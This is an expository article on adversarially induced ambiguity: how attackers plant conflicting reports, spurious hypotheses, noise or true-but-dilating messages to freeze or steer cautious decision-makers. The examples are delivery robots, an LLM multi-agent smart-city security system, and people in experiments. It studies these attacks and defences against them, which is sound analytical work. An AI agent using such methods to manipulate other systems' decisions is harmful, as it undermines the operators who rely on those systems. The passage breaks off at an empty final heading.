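# Adversarially induced ambiguity: freezing or steering cautious AI agents by feeding them doubt

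## Cautious agents and what an attack on their caution aims at

Adversarially induced ambiguity is an attack on a cautious decision-maker that adds to its doubts. Many automated systems have a safe default, such as stopping, declining to answer, or asking a human, for cases where their evidence fits several accounts of the world. People and institutions do much the same. An adversary who can make the evidence look more ambiguous than it is can trigger that default, or push the decision-maker into another action it would choose only as a hedge.

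Suppose a delivery robot is following a footpath that its map shows as clear, and an attacker has put up a false sign announcing roadworks ahead. The robot's camera reads the sign correctly and its software hasn't failed, but the sign contradicts the map, and its designers programmed it to stop and call an operator in such cases. The attacker only has to make the robot unsure whether the path is clear, not convince it that there are roadworks.

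### Ambiguity and the credal set

Decision theorists call uncertainty *risk* when an agent knows the probabilities but not the outcome, and *ambiguity* when it is unsure which probabilities are right. Ellsberg (1961) drew attention to the difference in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. His best-known example is an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single assignment of probabilities is consistent with both.

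Ellsberg held that reasonable people make such choices deliberately, but it is less certain how many do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which the pattern appeared less often than most accounts assume. It also reports a rival interpretation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who think people carry over a habit from real life, where anyone who offers a bet may have an edge over them. If they are right, wariness of unknown odds is partly a defence against opponents.

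A single probability function cannot represent this kind of doubt. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys the large literature on alternatives. One common alternative is a *credal set*, the set of all probability distributions that the agent treats as possible. For the urn, every distribution in the set gives red a probability of one third, while the probability of blue ranges from zero to two thirds. Each member of the set is a *model*, a hypothesis that gives a probability to each outcome of each action.

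The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. When evidence arrives, every member updates its opinion by conditional probability, and a member is removed only if it had given that evidence zero probability. A vague model that gives everything some probability is therefore never removed this way. More evidence can also move the members' opinions further apart. When every possible answer to a question would do this, the effect is called dilation.

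### Three cautious rules

Suppose the robot's credal set holds two models. Going on earns 12 points if the footpath is clear and loses 28 if the robot drops into a trench. A detour through a side street earns 7 points if the street is open and loses 3 if the robot has to turn back. Stopping and calling the operator earns 0 in every case. Under the map model, the chance of a trench is 5 percent and the chance of a blocked side street is 10 percent. Under the sign model, both are 80 percent, since roadworks tend to spill over. The expected values are calculated from these figures. The last column gives each action's largest regret, which is its biggest shortfall from the best action under the same model.

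| Action | Map model | Sign model | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | 10 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Take the detour | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Stop and call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the formulas below, $M$ is the credal set and $E_m(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$ under model $m$. Under the *maxmin rule* the agent chooses the action whose expected value is highest under the model worst for that action:

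$$\max_{a}\ \min_{m \in M} E_m(a)$$

The robot compares the worst-case values −20, −1 and 0, and stops. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized this maxmin rule in 1989. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) explains it as a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution in the agent's set that hurts the agent most, and maxmin is the best the agent can do. In this game, the agent has already drawn up the set, but a real adversary may be able to add to it.

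Under the *unanimity rule* the agent leaves the status quo $s$ only for an action that is better under every model in the set:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ over } s \text{ only if } E_m(a) > E_m(s) \text{ for every } m \in M$$

The robot's status quo is standing still. Going on and taking the detour are both better than standing still under the map model and worse under the sign model, so the robot stays where it is. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) points out that a ranking by unanimity is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some pairs of actions unranked, and the agent still has to do something. The paper treats a maxmin-type rule as a cautious way to fill the gaps. Designers often use a simpler solution and name a *fallback action*, which the agent takes when no other action passes its test.

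The third rule is *minimax regret*, under which the agent chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{a}\ \max_{m \in M} \Bigl( \max_{b} E_m(b) - E_m(a) \Bigr)$$

Leonard Savage proposed the idea in 1951 for problems with no probabilities, and the version here applies it to expected values. The robot now takes the detour because its largest regret for that choice is 4 points, compared with 10 for stopping and 20 for going on.

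With the map model alone, a robot goes on under any of these rules. Adding the sign model makes it stop under two of them and take the side street under the third. A robot that instead assigns a single probability to the sign being right and averages over the two models goes on if that probability is below about 17 percent, takes the side street between 17 and 86 percent, and stops only above 86 percent. An adversary therefore has to make the sign very believable to stop the averaging robot, but can stop the maxmin robot just by getting the sign model into the set, however little credence the model deserves.

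Designers still want caution. A robot that acts on its best guess will sometimes be wrong without hesitating, and a late parcel does far less harm than a robot that falls into a trench or runs over a pedestrian. Designers also can't count on having listed the right model, an assumption that Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues consider often questionable. Their rule is more prudent than maxmin because it also guards against models outside the agent's list, giving them less weight the further they are from it.

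The philosopher Jon Williamson has objected that agents with credal sets face paralysis, since the probability functions in a set can disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that being able to represent such disagreement is one of the reasons for using sets. That seems a fair answer when nobody is trying to manipulate the agent, because the functions then disagree about as often as the evidence is poor. It is less reassuring when someone else can influence how often they disagree.

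### What the adversary can touch and what it knows

A threat model specifies what an adversary can access, what it knows and what it wants. Here the adversary may be able to plant evidence, as with the sign, or a forged document, or a log entry that contradicts the others. It may dazzle a camera or jam a positioning signal, which damages the true evidence. It may corrupt the data used to estimate the agent's models before the robot leaves the depot. If the agent accepts explanations from a shared hazard database or from other agents, the adversary can also submit a hypothesis directly. A *spurious model* is a false model that an adversary gets the agent to take seriously by any of these routes. The threat model excludes adversaries that can rewrite the agent's decision rule or values, since they would not need to induce doubt.

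*Swarm-Driven Multi-Agent Reasoning for Smart City Security* (Jamshidi, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this kind of adversary for a system built on language models. Several agents examine a city's network traffic, protocols, identities and timing. Each proposes an interpretation, and a consensus procedure weighs the proposals. The attacker can work from outside, from a semi-trusted position or through compromised devices, but the modules that coordinate and verify the agents' work remain trustworthy. Besides attacking the city itself, the attacker feeds the agents misleading, incomplete and contradictory evidence to keep the consensus margin small over time. This margin is the lead in support that one threat hypothesis has over its strongest rival.

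In the same threat model, a smaller lead also makes the attack harder to detect. But the hypotheses there compete by weight, as in the averaging robot, and do not form a credal set. The results measure how stable the agents' consensus was (agreement between agents averaged 0.82, for instance), but not how often an attacker made the system hold back when it should have acted. The paper is evidence that security researchers take the aim seriously, but not yet evidence that the attack works.

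An adversary's knowledge of the decision rule limits what it can achieve. Someone who knows only that the robot stops when its evidence conflicts can freeze it by trial and error. A thief waiting in the side street also needs to know which rule the robot follows, because the sign that diverts a minimax-regret robot only stops a maxmin robot. The thief must also know which actions the robot can take and roughly how much its designers value each outcome.

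### Freezing, steering and ordinary deception

*Freezing* an agent means making it take its fallback action when it would otherwise have done something else. *Steering* means making it take a particular action the adversary chose. Often the adversary only wants inaction. A cigarette company gains from every year regulators wait for better evidence, and someone who wants robotaxis off a street gains when one stands still. The two aims coincide when the adversary's chosen action is the fallback, as when a thief wants a robot to stop where it is.

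Both differ from ordinary deception, which makes an agent confident of something false. If the robot fully believed the sign, only the sign model would remain, and the robot would stop under all three rules because stopping is the best action under that model. The minimax-regret robot turns into the side street only while the map model is still in its set. The detour is not the best action under either model, so the thief in the side street needs the robot to doubt both the sign and the map.

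*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) draws a similar distinction between "A-type" deceptions, which increase ambiguity, and "M-type" deceptions, which mislead by making one wrong alternative more attractive. It gives the German build-up before the attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 as an example of the M-type. Germany passed the build-up off as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain, and Stalin, who expected an ultimatum before any attack, was confident but mistaken.

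The Allies' Plan Bodyguard, which covered the Normandy landings, contained many A-type deceptions. It threatened invasions of Scandinavia, other parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these threats more plausible than others, but together they contributed to Hitler's decision to keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that he needed in France. This was closer to steering him into hedging than to freezing him. Daniel and colleagues also expect ambiguity to cause delay, as the target waits for information that might settle the matter. Current doctrine still anticipates this effect. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes a delayed decision and "operational paralysis" among the anticipated effects.

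In practice, the two types of deception overlap. A deception meant to mislead often ends up increasing ambiguity, because the target resists the false conclusion or delays choosing. This is a partial failure against a human commander, but it can achieve everything the deceiver wanted if the target is an agent that stops whenever it is unsure.

According to Daniel and colleagues, an A-type deception works only if the lies are plausible enough, and matter enough to the target, that the target cannot ignore them. Both conditions also apply to spurious models. Plausibility corresponds to an *admission test*, the standard a model must meet to enter or stay in the credal set. To matter, a model must also affect the agent's decision once it is in the set. A rival to the map model that put the chance of a trench at 6 percent instead of 5, but was otherwise identical, would pass almost any admission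 test and leave the decision unchanged, since going on would still be worth 9.6 points.

The military record is weaker evidence than the stories suggest. Daniel and colleagues would judge a deception by whether the deceiver benefited from what the target did, but they concede that nobody can know whether the target's existing uncertainty would have caused the same delay anyway. With an artificial agent, a tester can at least make that comparison by running the same decision with and without the added model.

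When can added doubt alone change what a cautious agent does? Here, "alone" means that the true model stays in the agent's set throughout, the street and the value of each outcome don't change, and the agent never comes to believe that the trench exists.

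## Four ways to make an agent less certain

An adversary who wants to exploit an agent's caution first has to introduce doubt into its credal set, and the standard method of updating makes this harder. An agent that starts with a fixed set and conditions each member on the evidence can revise its models but can't gain new ones. If a robot starts with only the map model and sees the roadworks sign, it will revise its one opinion about the trench by an amount that depends on how common false signs are under that model. To end up with two models, as the robot in the earlier example did, it has to do something other than conditioning.

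The adversary therefore has four main routes. It can send conflicting reports whose reliability the agent cannot judge, suggest a hypothesis the agent had not considered, add noise that keeps the members from converging, or tell the agent something true that makes them disagree more. Suggesting a new hypothesis adds a member, while the other three routes affect how much the existing members disagree.

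Conditioning also helps the adversary because some questions are certain to widen the agent's range for an event, but none is certain to give it a range inside the old one. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove the second claim using the member of the agent's set that gives the event the lowest probability. That probability is an average of the probabilities the member would give after each possible answer, so at least one answer must leave it as low or lower. The same argument works at the top of the range. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, found exceptions only where the range excludes its own end points and the experiment has infinitely many outcomes. Evidence can still shorten a range by moving it, say towards zero, but the agent can't count on that in advance.

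### Conflicting reports

Suppose a robot is on a stretch of footpath with no side street, and all its models put the chance of a trench ahead at 5 percent. Going on is worth 10 points and is better than stopping until the chance of a trench passes 30 percent. Two anonymous reports then arrive through a shared hazard database, an honest one that the path is clear and a false one that somebody has dug it up.

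If the robot assumes each source is right 70 percent of the time, the reports cancel and its estimate of the chance of a trench stays at 5 percent. If it instead knows only that each source is right between 50 and 90 percent of the time, and that the two err independently, it has to consider a range of models. In one, the source of the false report is right 90 percent of the time and the honest source 50 percent, which puts the chance of a trench at 32 percent. In another, those accuracies are swapped and the chance is 0.6 percent. Going on now has a worst case of about −0.9 points, so a maxmin robot stops.

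The honest report gave no protection because its source may be right only half the time, which would make the report worthless. More honest reports of the same quality would not lower the 32 percent either, but a second false one would raise it to 81 percent. The robot's best defence is to check its sources against hazards it has already met, which would narrow the range of possible reliabilities and weaken the attack.

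### A hypothesis the agent had not considered

An agent can have exact probabilities for everything it has considered and still have none for a new event that someone mentions. Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem, restated by Caprio and Seidenfeld, that the agent's existing probabilities either fix the probability of the new event or confine it to an interval. If the robot puts the chance of any trench at 5 percent and someone mentions a trench dug by the gas company, the probability of that trench must lie between 0 and 5 percent. A gas leak has no logical link to anything the robot has considered, so its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

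The gap grows quickly with the size of the model. Gong and Meng point out that adding one variable to a fully specified model of $p$ variables leaves as many as $2^p$ new relationships unspecified, one for each subset of the old variables. With ten variables, that is 1,024 relationships. Even under the strong assumption that all the variables are jointly normal, a mean and eleven covariances remain unspecified.

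In Caprio and Seidenfeld's reading, de Finetti advised thinking hard enough to name a single number within the interval. This removes the ambiguity, but an agent with no evidence about gas leaks has little to base the number on. An agent that keeps the whole interval represents its ignorance more accurately but is easier to stop. Making a suggestion is the adversary's easiest route because it requires no evidence, but it works only if the suggestion passes the agent's admission test.

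### Noise, and sets that never narrow

An adversary can also keep an agent from resolving doubt it already has. Suppose the robot holds both the map model and the sign model, which put the probability of a trench between 5 and 80 percent, and its camera shows a clear path. If the camera is right 95 percent of the time, the range drops to between 0.3 and 17 percent and the robot goes on. If an attacker shines a lamp at the lens so that the camera is right only 55 percent of the time, the range is still 4 to 77 percent.

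A robot that knows how bad the glare is can compensate by looking for longer, but one that doesn't know is worse off. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) illustrates this with an urn of ten balls, which is equally likely to hold nine red and one black or the reverse. An observer sees one ball drawn from a copy of the urn, to which someone may have added 45 balls of each colour. If the ball is red and the copy has no extra balls, the chance of drawing red from the original urn is 82 percent. With the extra balls, it is only 53 percent. An observer who knew about the extra balls could draw repeatedly, with replacement, but would need red to lead black by fourteen draws to learn as much as from one draw without them, which takes about 175 draws on average. An observer who doesn't know whether balls were added has to allow for the red ball being either strong or weak evidence.

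Epstein and Halevy give the early COVID-19 pandemic as an example with no adversary. A high rate of severe illness among confirmed cases could mean that the virus was dangerous, or that doctors were testing only people who were already very ill. They suggest that ambiguity may persist for a long time when the signals themselves are hard to interpret.

Even clean evidence has no effect on some sets, a problem known as *belief inertia*. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) describes an urn of 100 red, blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions. The agent draws balls one at a time, putting each back, and its set has one member for each possible mix. Every member treats the draws as independent, so a red ball doesn't change any member's forecast for the next draw. After the first red ball, the agent can discard the mixes that contain no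 red, but it learns nothing from further red balls.

Gong and Meng prove more generally that if an agent's probability range for an event runs from 0 to 1, conditioning each model in its set on new evidence leaves that range unchanged, provided the evidence's lowest probability in the set is above zero. An adversary can use this to make doubt permanent. A model that gives a trench probability 1 will still do so after any photograph to which it gave a nonzero probability. If the adversary adds a model that gives a clear path probability 1, no photograph that both models allow can narrow the agent's range. A designer who tries to be neutral by starting the agent with every possible model creates the same permanent doubt.

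Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem inertia is. According to Hibshman and Weninger, Peter Walley regarded it as the natural result of starting with no information, Susanna Rinard denies that a completely imprecise set describes a possible state of mind, and Aron Vallinder thinks the problem is widespread on some interpretations of these sets. Hibshman and Weninger propose giving the agent opinions about which members of the set are more credible. If those opinions were uniform, one red ball would raise the probability of another from a third to about 0.51. In their simulations, such higher-order opinions tend towards uniformity, but the general claim is a conjecture. The remedy also moves the agent some way back towards averaging over its models, which credal sets were meant to avoid.

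### A true message that widens the range

Dilation can make an agent less certain using only true, noise-free information. Suppose coin X is fair, coin Y lands heads with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent treats the coins as independent. Someone tosses both out of the agent's sight, and a truthful witness tells the agent whether they match.

Let $q$ be the chance of heads on Y according to one member of the set. For that member,

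$$P(X\text{ heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q + 0.5\,(1-q)} = q$$

and if the coins differ, the same calculation gives $1-q$. Since $q$ can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent's probability for heads on X goes from exactly 0.5 to the range 0.1 to 0.9, whichever answer it hears. A bet that pays 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails was worth 2.5. Its worst case is now 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so a maxmin agent declines it.

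Doubt about Y, which had no bearing on the bet, has become doubt about X. A member that expects Y to land heads takes a match as good evidence of heads on X, and a member that expects tails takes it as evidence of tails. The witness revealed nothing about Y's bias, since every member had given a match a probability of one half.

The trick works on the robot too. Suppose a message states that there is a trench if and only if a certain contractor is at work today. The message is true, because there is no trench and the contractor has the day off, so checking it for accuracy would not help. Suppose also that the robot had seen no connection between the two, and that its estimate of the chance that the contractor is working is a range from 10 to 90 percent. After the message, its range for a trench becomes 0.6 to 32 percent, the same range the conflicting reports produced, and a maxmin robot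 with no side street again stops.

To cause dilation, the adversary has to find a fact whose direction of relevance the agent doesn't know. I. J. Good described dilation in 1974, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in depth in 1993. Gong and Meng report a theorem of Seidenfeld and Wasserman's that dilation can occur only if the set contains a member for which the event and the answer are independent. In the coin example, this is the member that gives Y an even chance of heads. If every member instead put Y's chance of heads between 0.6 and 0.9, a match would favour heads under all of them. The range for X would move to 0.6 to 0.9 after a match and 0.1 to 0.4 after a mismatch, and only the mismatch would threaten the bet.

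### What other updating rules would do

The calculation used *full Bayesian updating*, which conditions every member on the message. *Maximum-likelihood updating*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized in 1993, keeps and conditions only the members that assigned the message the highest probability. Both rules give the same result in the coin example, because every member assigned a match a probability of one half.

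*Dempster's rule* does not fit that example as it stands. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer designed it for belief functions, which assign probability to groups of outcomes without dividing it up within a group, and a set of probabilities in which the coins are independent does not have that form. The rule fits if the agent assumes only that Y's chance of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and allows that chance to depend on how X landed. Full Bayesian updating sets the top of the new range to the largest ratio of $P(X\text{ heads and match})$ to $P(\text{match})$. Dempster's rule instead divides the largest value of the first by the largest value of the second, which here is 0.45 divided by 0.9, or 0.5. The bottom of the range is also 0.5. The table gives the probability of heads on X after a match, calculated from the definitions of the rules.

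| Updating rule | Coins independent | Y may depend on X |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dempster's rule | does not apply | 0.5 |

Gong and Meng give a more extreme version, in which Y is a fight that nobody knows anything about, between a boxer and a wrestler. Full Bayesian updating widens the coin's probability range to 0 to 1, while Dempster's rule leaves it at one half. They trace the difference to what the witness might have meant. If the witness happened to see both events, any relationship between them is possible and the wide range is reasonable. If the coin somehow decides the fight, one half is reasonable for both the coin and the fight.

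An agent that used Dempster's rule would still take the bet on X. But the rule exposes it to a different attack, which Gong and Meng illustrate with an old puzzle. A lottery has picked one of three condemned prisoners for parole, and prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who has lost. Nobody knows how the guard chooses a name if both have lost. Full Bayesian updating changes A's chance from one third to a range of zero to one half. Dempster's rule changes it to exactly one half, whichever name the guard gives, and this makes A easy to exploit. Before the guard answers, A will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if someone else is paroled. Afterwards he will pay 45 cents for one that pays $1 if he is paroled, spending $1.05 in total for a guaranteed return of $1.

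Full Bayesian updating never allows such a sure loss, so some theorists consider it the only proper rule. It also gives the widest probability ranges of the rules Gong and Meng compare. They note that when probabilities serve as betting prices, dilation only keeps the agent out of a bet and violates no principle of rational choice. But an adversary may want to keep the agent out, and would then prefer that it use full Bayesian updating. An adversary who wants the agent's money would prefer that it use Dempster's rule.

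### Experiments on ambiguous information

*Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) tested a close variant of the two-coin example on 91 Princeton students. Each student first valued a $20 bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. In a second round, a computer announced the colour drawn from such an urn, but a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the announcement was true or false. The students then chose a colour and valued the bet again. Whether the announcement is true corresponds to coin Y, so both full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating predict that anyone averse to ambiguity will value the bet less after either announcement.

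The researchers dropped two students who gave dominated answers. They classed 35 of the other 89 as ambiguity-averse because they valued a bet on a known urn above one on an unknown urn. Of these 35, 57 percent did not change their valuation after the messages and 31 percent lowered it. More strongly averse students were no more likely to react. Among the 17 students who liked ambiguity, 59 percent raised their valuation, so students were not simply ignoring the messages.

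Shishkin and Ortoleva offer two explanations. People may disregard information that can only hurt them, or they may plan ahead, as an updating rule by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff prescribes. Before the witness speaks, a plan to take the bet on coin X regardless of the answer is worth 2.5 under every model, since the message doesn't change how often X lands heads. An agent that makes this plan and keeps to it is immune to dilation here. But its choice after the message then depends partly on what would have happened had the message been different, which many theorists consider irrational.

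The result matters for two theories of deliberate ambiguity, one by Subir Bose and Ludovic Renou and the other by Dorian Beauchêne, Jian Li and Ming Li. In both, a communicator gains by sending messages that may or may not be truthful, and Shishkin and Ortoleva observe that the theories depend on the audience's beliefs dilating. The experiment had only 35 ambiguity-averse students, and nearly a third of them reacted as predicted, but it is still evidence against assuming that a true but unhelpful message will freeze a typical person.

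Epstein and Halevy found that unclear signals change how people update. They recruited 154 people in Toronto and analysed the answers of the 129 whose choices met basic consistency conditions. Participants estimated the chance of drawing their colour from the ten-ball urn, before and after each possible signal. One group knew that the experimenters had added five balls of each colour to the copy, while the other knew only that they had added either none or 45 of each. A Bayesian's estimate before the signal equals the average of their estimates after the two signals. About 50 percent of the first group came close to this, but only 32 percent of the second did.

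The departures went in both directions. The share of people who became less confident on average grew from 20 to 32 percent, and the share who became more confident grew from 30 to 36 percent. Nearly everyone who saw an unclear signal against their colour also reacted to it less than a Bayesian who thought the two paddings equally likely would. People may therefore heavily discount dubious bad news planted by an adversary, whereas a maxmin agent would act on the worst reading of it.

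Software has such habits only if someone builds them in. An agent that applies full Bayesian updating to every message and then follows the maxmin rule will decline the bet on coin X each time, although heads still comes up half the time.

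## When more doubt makes an agent stop

A wider credal set does not always change what an agent does. On the stretch of footpath with no side street, going on is better than stopping as long as the chance of a trench is below 30 percent. If the chances in the robot's set ranged from 1 to 25 percent, the robot would keep going under any of the three cautious rules. To freeze it, an adversary has to widen the set past a threshold, which depends on the robot's decision rule and on how safe the fallback looks.

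### A fallback with a fixed value

The simplest case is a fallback with the same value $v$ under every model, such as stopping and calling the operator for 0 points. A maxmin agent then stops when

$$\min_{m \in M} E_m(a) < v \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

For the agent to stop, each alternative must be worth less than the fallback under at least one model. A single model can be enough for all of them, as the one suggested by the roadworks sign was for both the footpath and the detour. Otherwise, the adversary can supply a separate model for each alternative, and these models need not be consistent with each other.

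Adding a model can only lower an action's worst case or leave it unchanged, while the fallback's value stays at $v$. A maxmin agent that has frozen therefore stays frozen no matter how many models it adds. It will act again only if someone removes a model or offers it a new action.

Using a separate model for each action may not stop an agent that can randomize. Suppose two paths lead round a pond, each worth 10 points if clear and −6 if blocked, and the robot has one model in which only the north path is blocked and another in which only the south path is. Both paths have a worst case of −6, so a maxmin robot that can't randomize stops. But choosing between them by tossing a fair coin has an expected value of 2 points under either model. If a blocked path were worth −20 instead, the coin toss would be worth −5 and the robot would stop. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, an agent that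 can randomize among its actions with any probabilities freezes only if some weighted average of its models makes every action worth less than the fallback.

The robot also has to abide by the toss. If it reconsiders after the toss selects north, its worst case is again −6, and it stops. Planning ahead raised the same difficulty for dilation.

### How much doubt is enough

So far a spurious model has counted in full as soon as it entered the set. A designer can limit its influence with *epsilon-contamination*, in which the agent trusts one model $m_0$ except for a share $\varepsilon$ of arbitrary error. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, define the resulting set as

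$$M_\varepsilon = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0 + \varepsilon q : q \in Q\}$$

where $Q$ contains the distributions that the error might follow. Suppose an action is worth 10 under the trusted model and −90 under the worst distribution in $Q$. Its worst case is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 10 + \varepsilon\cdot(-90) = 10 - 100\,\varepsilon$$

With a fallback worth 0, the agent stops once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.1. More generally, if the fallback is worth $v$ and the action is worth $T$ under the trusted model and $w$ at worst, the threshold is $(T-v)/(T-w)$.

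An adversary can push the agent past this threshold by making it trust its model less, which raises $\varepsilon$, or by getting it to consider a worse outcome, which lowers $w$. If the worst outcome were −990 instead of −90, the threshold would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, and if losses had no limit, any $\varepsilon$ above zero would stop the agent. Watson and Holmes assume that losses are bounded, which they consider reasonable for almost all applied problems. They note that statisticians usually keep $Q$ small, for instance by allowing only distributions with a single peak. If the designers could exclude every distribution under which the action is worth less than −40, the threshold would rise from 10 percent to 20 percent.

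An averaging agent that gave the worst distribution a weight of $\varepsilon$ would stop at the same point, but it would need a reason to think its errors take the worst form. If it expected half of them to be harmless, it would value the action at 10 − 50ε and carry on until $\varepsilon$ reached 20 percent.

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) calculates the effect of widening in a more realistic problem that John Rust studied in 1987. Each month, the manager of a bus depot either does basic maintenance on a bus, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or pays for a new engine, which resets the mileage to zero. Blesch and Eisenhauer estimated future mileage from 4,292 monthly records of 37 buses. They built sets of all mileage distributions that the data could not reject at a chosen confidence level, and solved for the policy that does best in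 the worst case.

A manager who uses only the estimate would choose basic maintenance for a bus at 75,000 miles with a probability of 25 percent, depending on other signs of wear. That probability rises to 33 percent with the 50 percent confidence set and to 43 percent with the 95 percent set. In the history of one simulated bus, the wider set delayed the first new engine from month 20 to month 24. Having less data also widens the set. Halving the observations raised the worst-case chance of a month with 10,000 miles or more from 2.5 to 3.2 percent.

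The model does produce a delay, but its size depends on costs that Blesch and Eisenhauer set above Rust's estimates so that mileage would matter to the decision. Basic maintenance is also not a fallback with a fixed value, since running an old engine costs more if the bus turns out to travel further. Doubt made basic maintenance more attractive in this problem because of how costs and mileage interact.

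### Inertia and the unanimity rule

When the fallback has a fixed value $v$, the maxmin and unanimity rules freeze an agent under the same conditions, because an action's worst case is above $v$ exactly when the action is better than the fallback under every model. If several actions beat the fallback in this way, the unanimity rule may not rank them, but the agent still has a reason to leave the fallback.

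The maxmin and unanimity rules can give different answers when the fallback's own value is in doubt. Suppose a shopkeeper would lose 100 in a flood, an insurer charges 15 for full cover, and the shopkeeper puts the chance of a flood at 10 percent. Staying uninsured has an expected cost of 10, so she does not buy. Conflicting reports about the river then widen her range to between 5 and 20 percent. The expected cost of staying uninsured is now 20 in the worst case, so under the maxmin rule she buys the insurance. Under the unanimity rule she still does not, because at 5 percent the cover costs more than the expected loss.

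Bewley (2002) drew this contrast in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which developed the unanimity rule as a theory of economic behaviour. He observed that maxmin agents would be very likely to buy insurance, while agents following the unanimity rule might not trade at all. He thought this could help explain why markets for some kinds of insurance don't exist.

Whenever a unanimity agent leaves the status quo, a maxmin agent with the same models does too. If an action is better than the status quo under every model, it is better under the model where that action does worst. The status quo is worth at least its own worst-case value under that model, so the action has the better worst case. The shopkeeper example shows that a maxmin agent can leave the status quo when a unanimity agent stays. A unanimity agent is therefore easier to freeze, and adding models can never get it moving, because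 an action must also beat the status quo under each new model.

Bewley's agents stay put because he added an assumption called *inertia*, under which an agent that cannot rank its options keeps to the status quo. Without inertia, its choice between those options would be arbitrary. Bewley said explicitly that inertia is "not a consequence of rationality", only consistent with it. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2018) describes such behaviour as deferring to nature, out of uncertainty about what to choose. It distinguishes this from deferring because someone else, or one's later self, will know more. A robot that calls its operator may be deferring for both reasons, but only the second makes waiting useful.

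Inertia also protects an agent against money pumps. An agent that chooses haphazardly between unranked options can pay a little for each of a series of exchanges and end up with the option it started with. Inertia prevents this because the agent exchanges only for something that is better under all its models. A designer who removes the status quo's privilege to make the agent harder to freeze therefore needs another protection against money pumps.

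The effect of doubt also depends on what counts as the status quo. In Bewley's account, the status quo is the agent's existing plan, so an agent that turns down a new alternative carries on as before. The unanimity robot in the earlier example stopped because its designers had made standing still the status quo. If they had chosen "continue the delivery", the robot would have kept moving when it saw the roadworks sign, because stopping is better under the sign model but worse under the map model. Similarly, regulators whose default is to leave a product on sale will leave it there while the science looks disputed. In both cases, the added doubt preserves whatever was already happening, which may be dangerous.

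Bewley could not derive inertia from good planning in every case. In one of his examples, a person decides how much to borrow while ignoring a small chance that someone will later offer her insurance. When the offer comes, she declines it because of inertia. If she had planned for the offer by borrowing slightly more and buying a little insurance, she would have done better under every probability distribution in her set. Similarly, a designer who expects others to manipulate an agent's doubts may do better to plan a response than to rely on the agent's inertia.

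### Counting missed gains

Minimax regret counts what the agent loses by stopping as well as what it loses by acting. Suppose an action is worth 10 under one model and −5 under another, and the fallback is worth 0. A maxmin agent stops because −5 is below 0. A minimax regret agent acts because its largest possible regret is 5 if it acts and 10 if it stops.

A minimax-regret agent choosing between one action and a fixed fallback freezes only when the largest possible loss from acting exceeds the largest possible gain. In the epsilon-contamination example, suppose also that the action is never worth more than 10. The largest regret from stopping is then 10, and the largest regret from acting is $100\varepsilon - 10$ whenever that is positive. The agent therefore freezes when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.2, twice the maxmin threshold.

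The table compares the rules for an agent with one action, worth 10 under the trusted model, and a fallback worth 0. An adversary adds one spurious model under which the action makes a loss. The averaging agent gives that model a weight of 5 percent. The last two columns show whether adding another model could make the agent act again, first if the fallback's value is fixed and then if the new model can lower it.

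| Rule | Loss needed to freeze the agent | Restart with fixed fallback | Restart if fallback can look worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Any | No | Yes |
| Unanimity | Any | No | No |
| Minimax regret | More than 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Averaging | More than 190 | Yes | Yes |

An agent that uses minimax regret can still freeze. Without the side street, the robot in the first example would stop under this rule too, because the loss of 20 under the sign model exceeds the gain of 10 under the map model. Minimax regret can also lead an agent to keep the status quo where maxmin would not. The shopkeeper would stay uninsured under minimax regret, because buying cover she turns out not to need wastes 10, while going without it costs her at most 5 more than the premium.

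Blesch and Eisenhauer's results give some support to the view that counting regret leads to less caution. They simulated many possible patterns of bus use, with 55 observations for each estimate, and asked how wide a confidence set the manager should have chosen before seeing any data. The best confidence level was 36 percent when judged by the worst expected performance (the maxmin standard) and 10 percent when judged by the largest regret. When judged by average performance over all the patterns, the plain estimate was best. A fairly narrow set was best even under the maxmin standard, because a policy designed for the worst distribution performs poorly under most others.

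### Doubt that causes action

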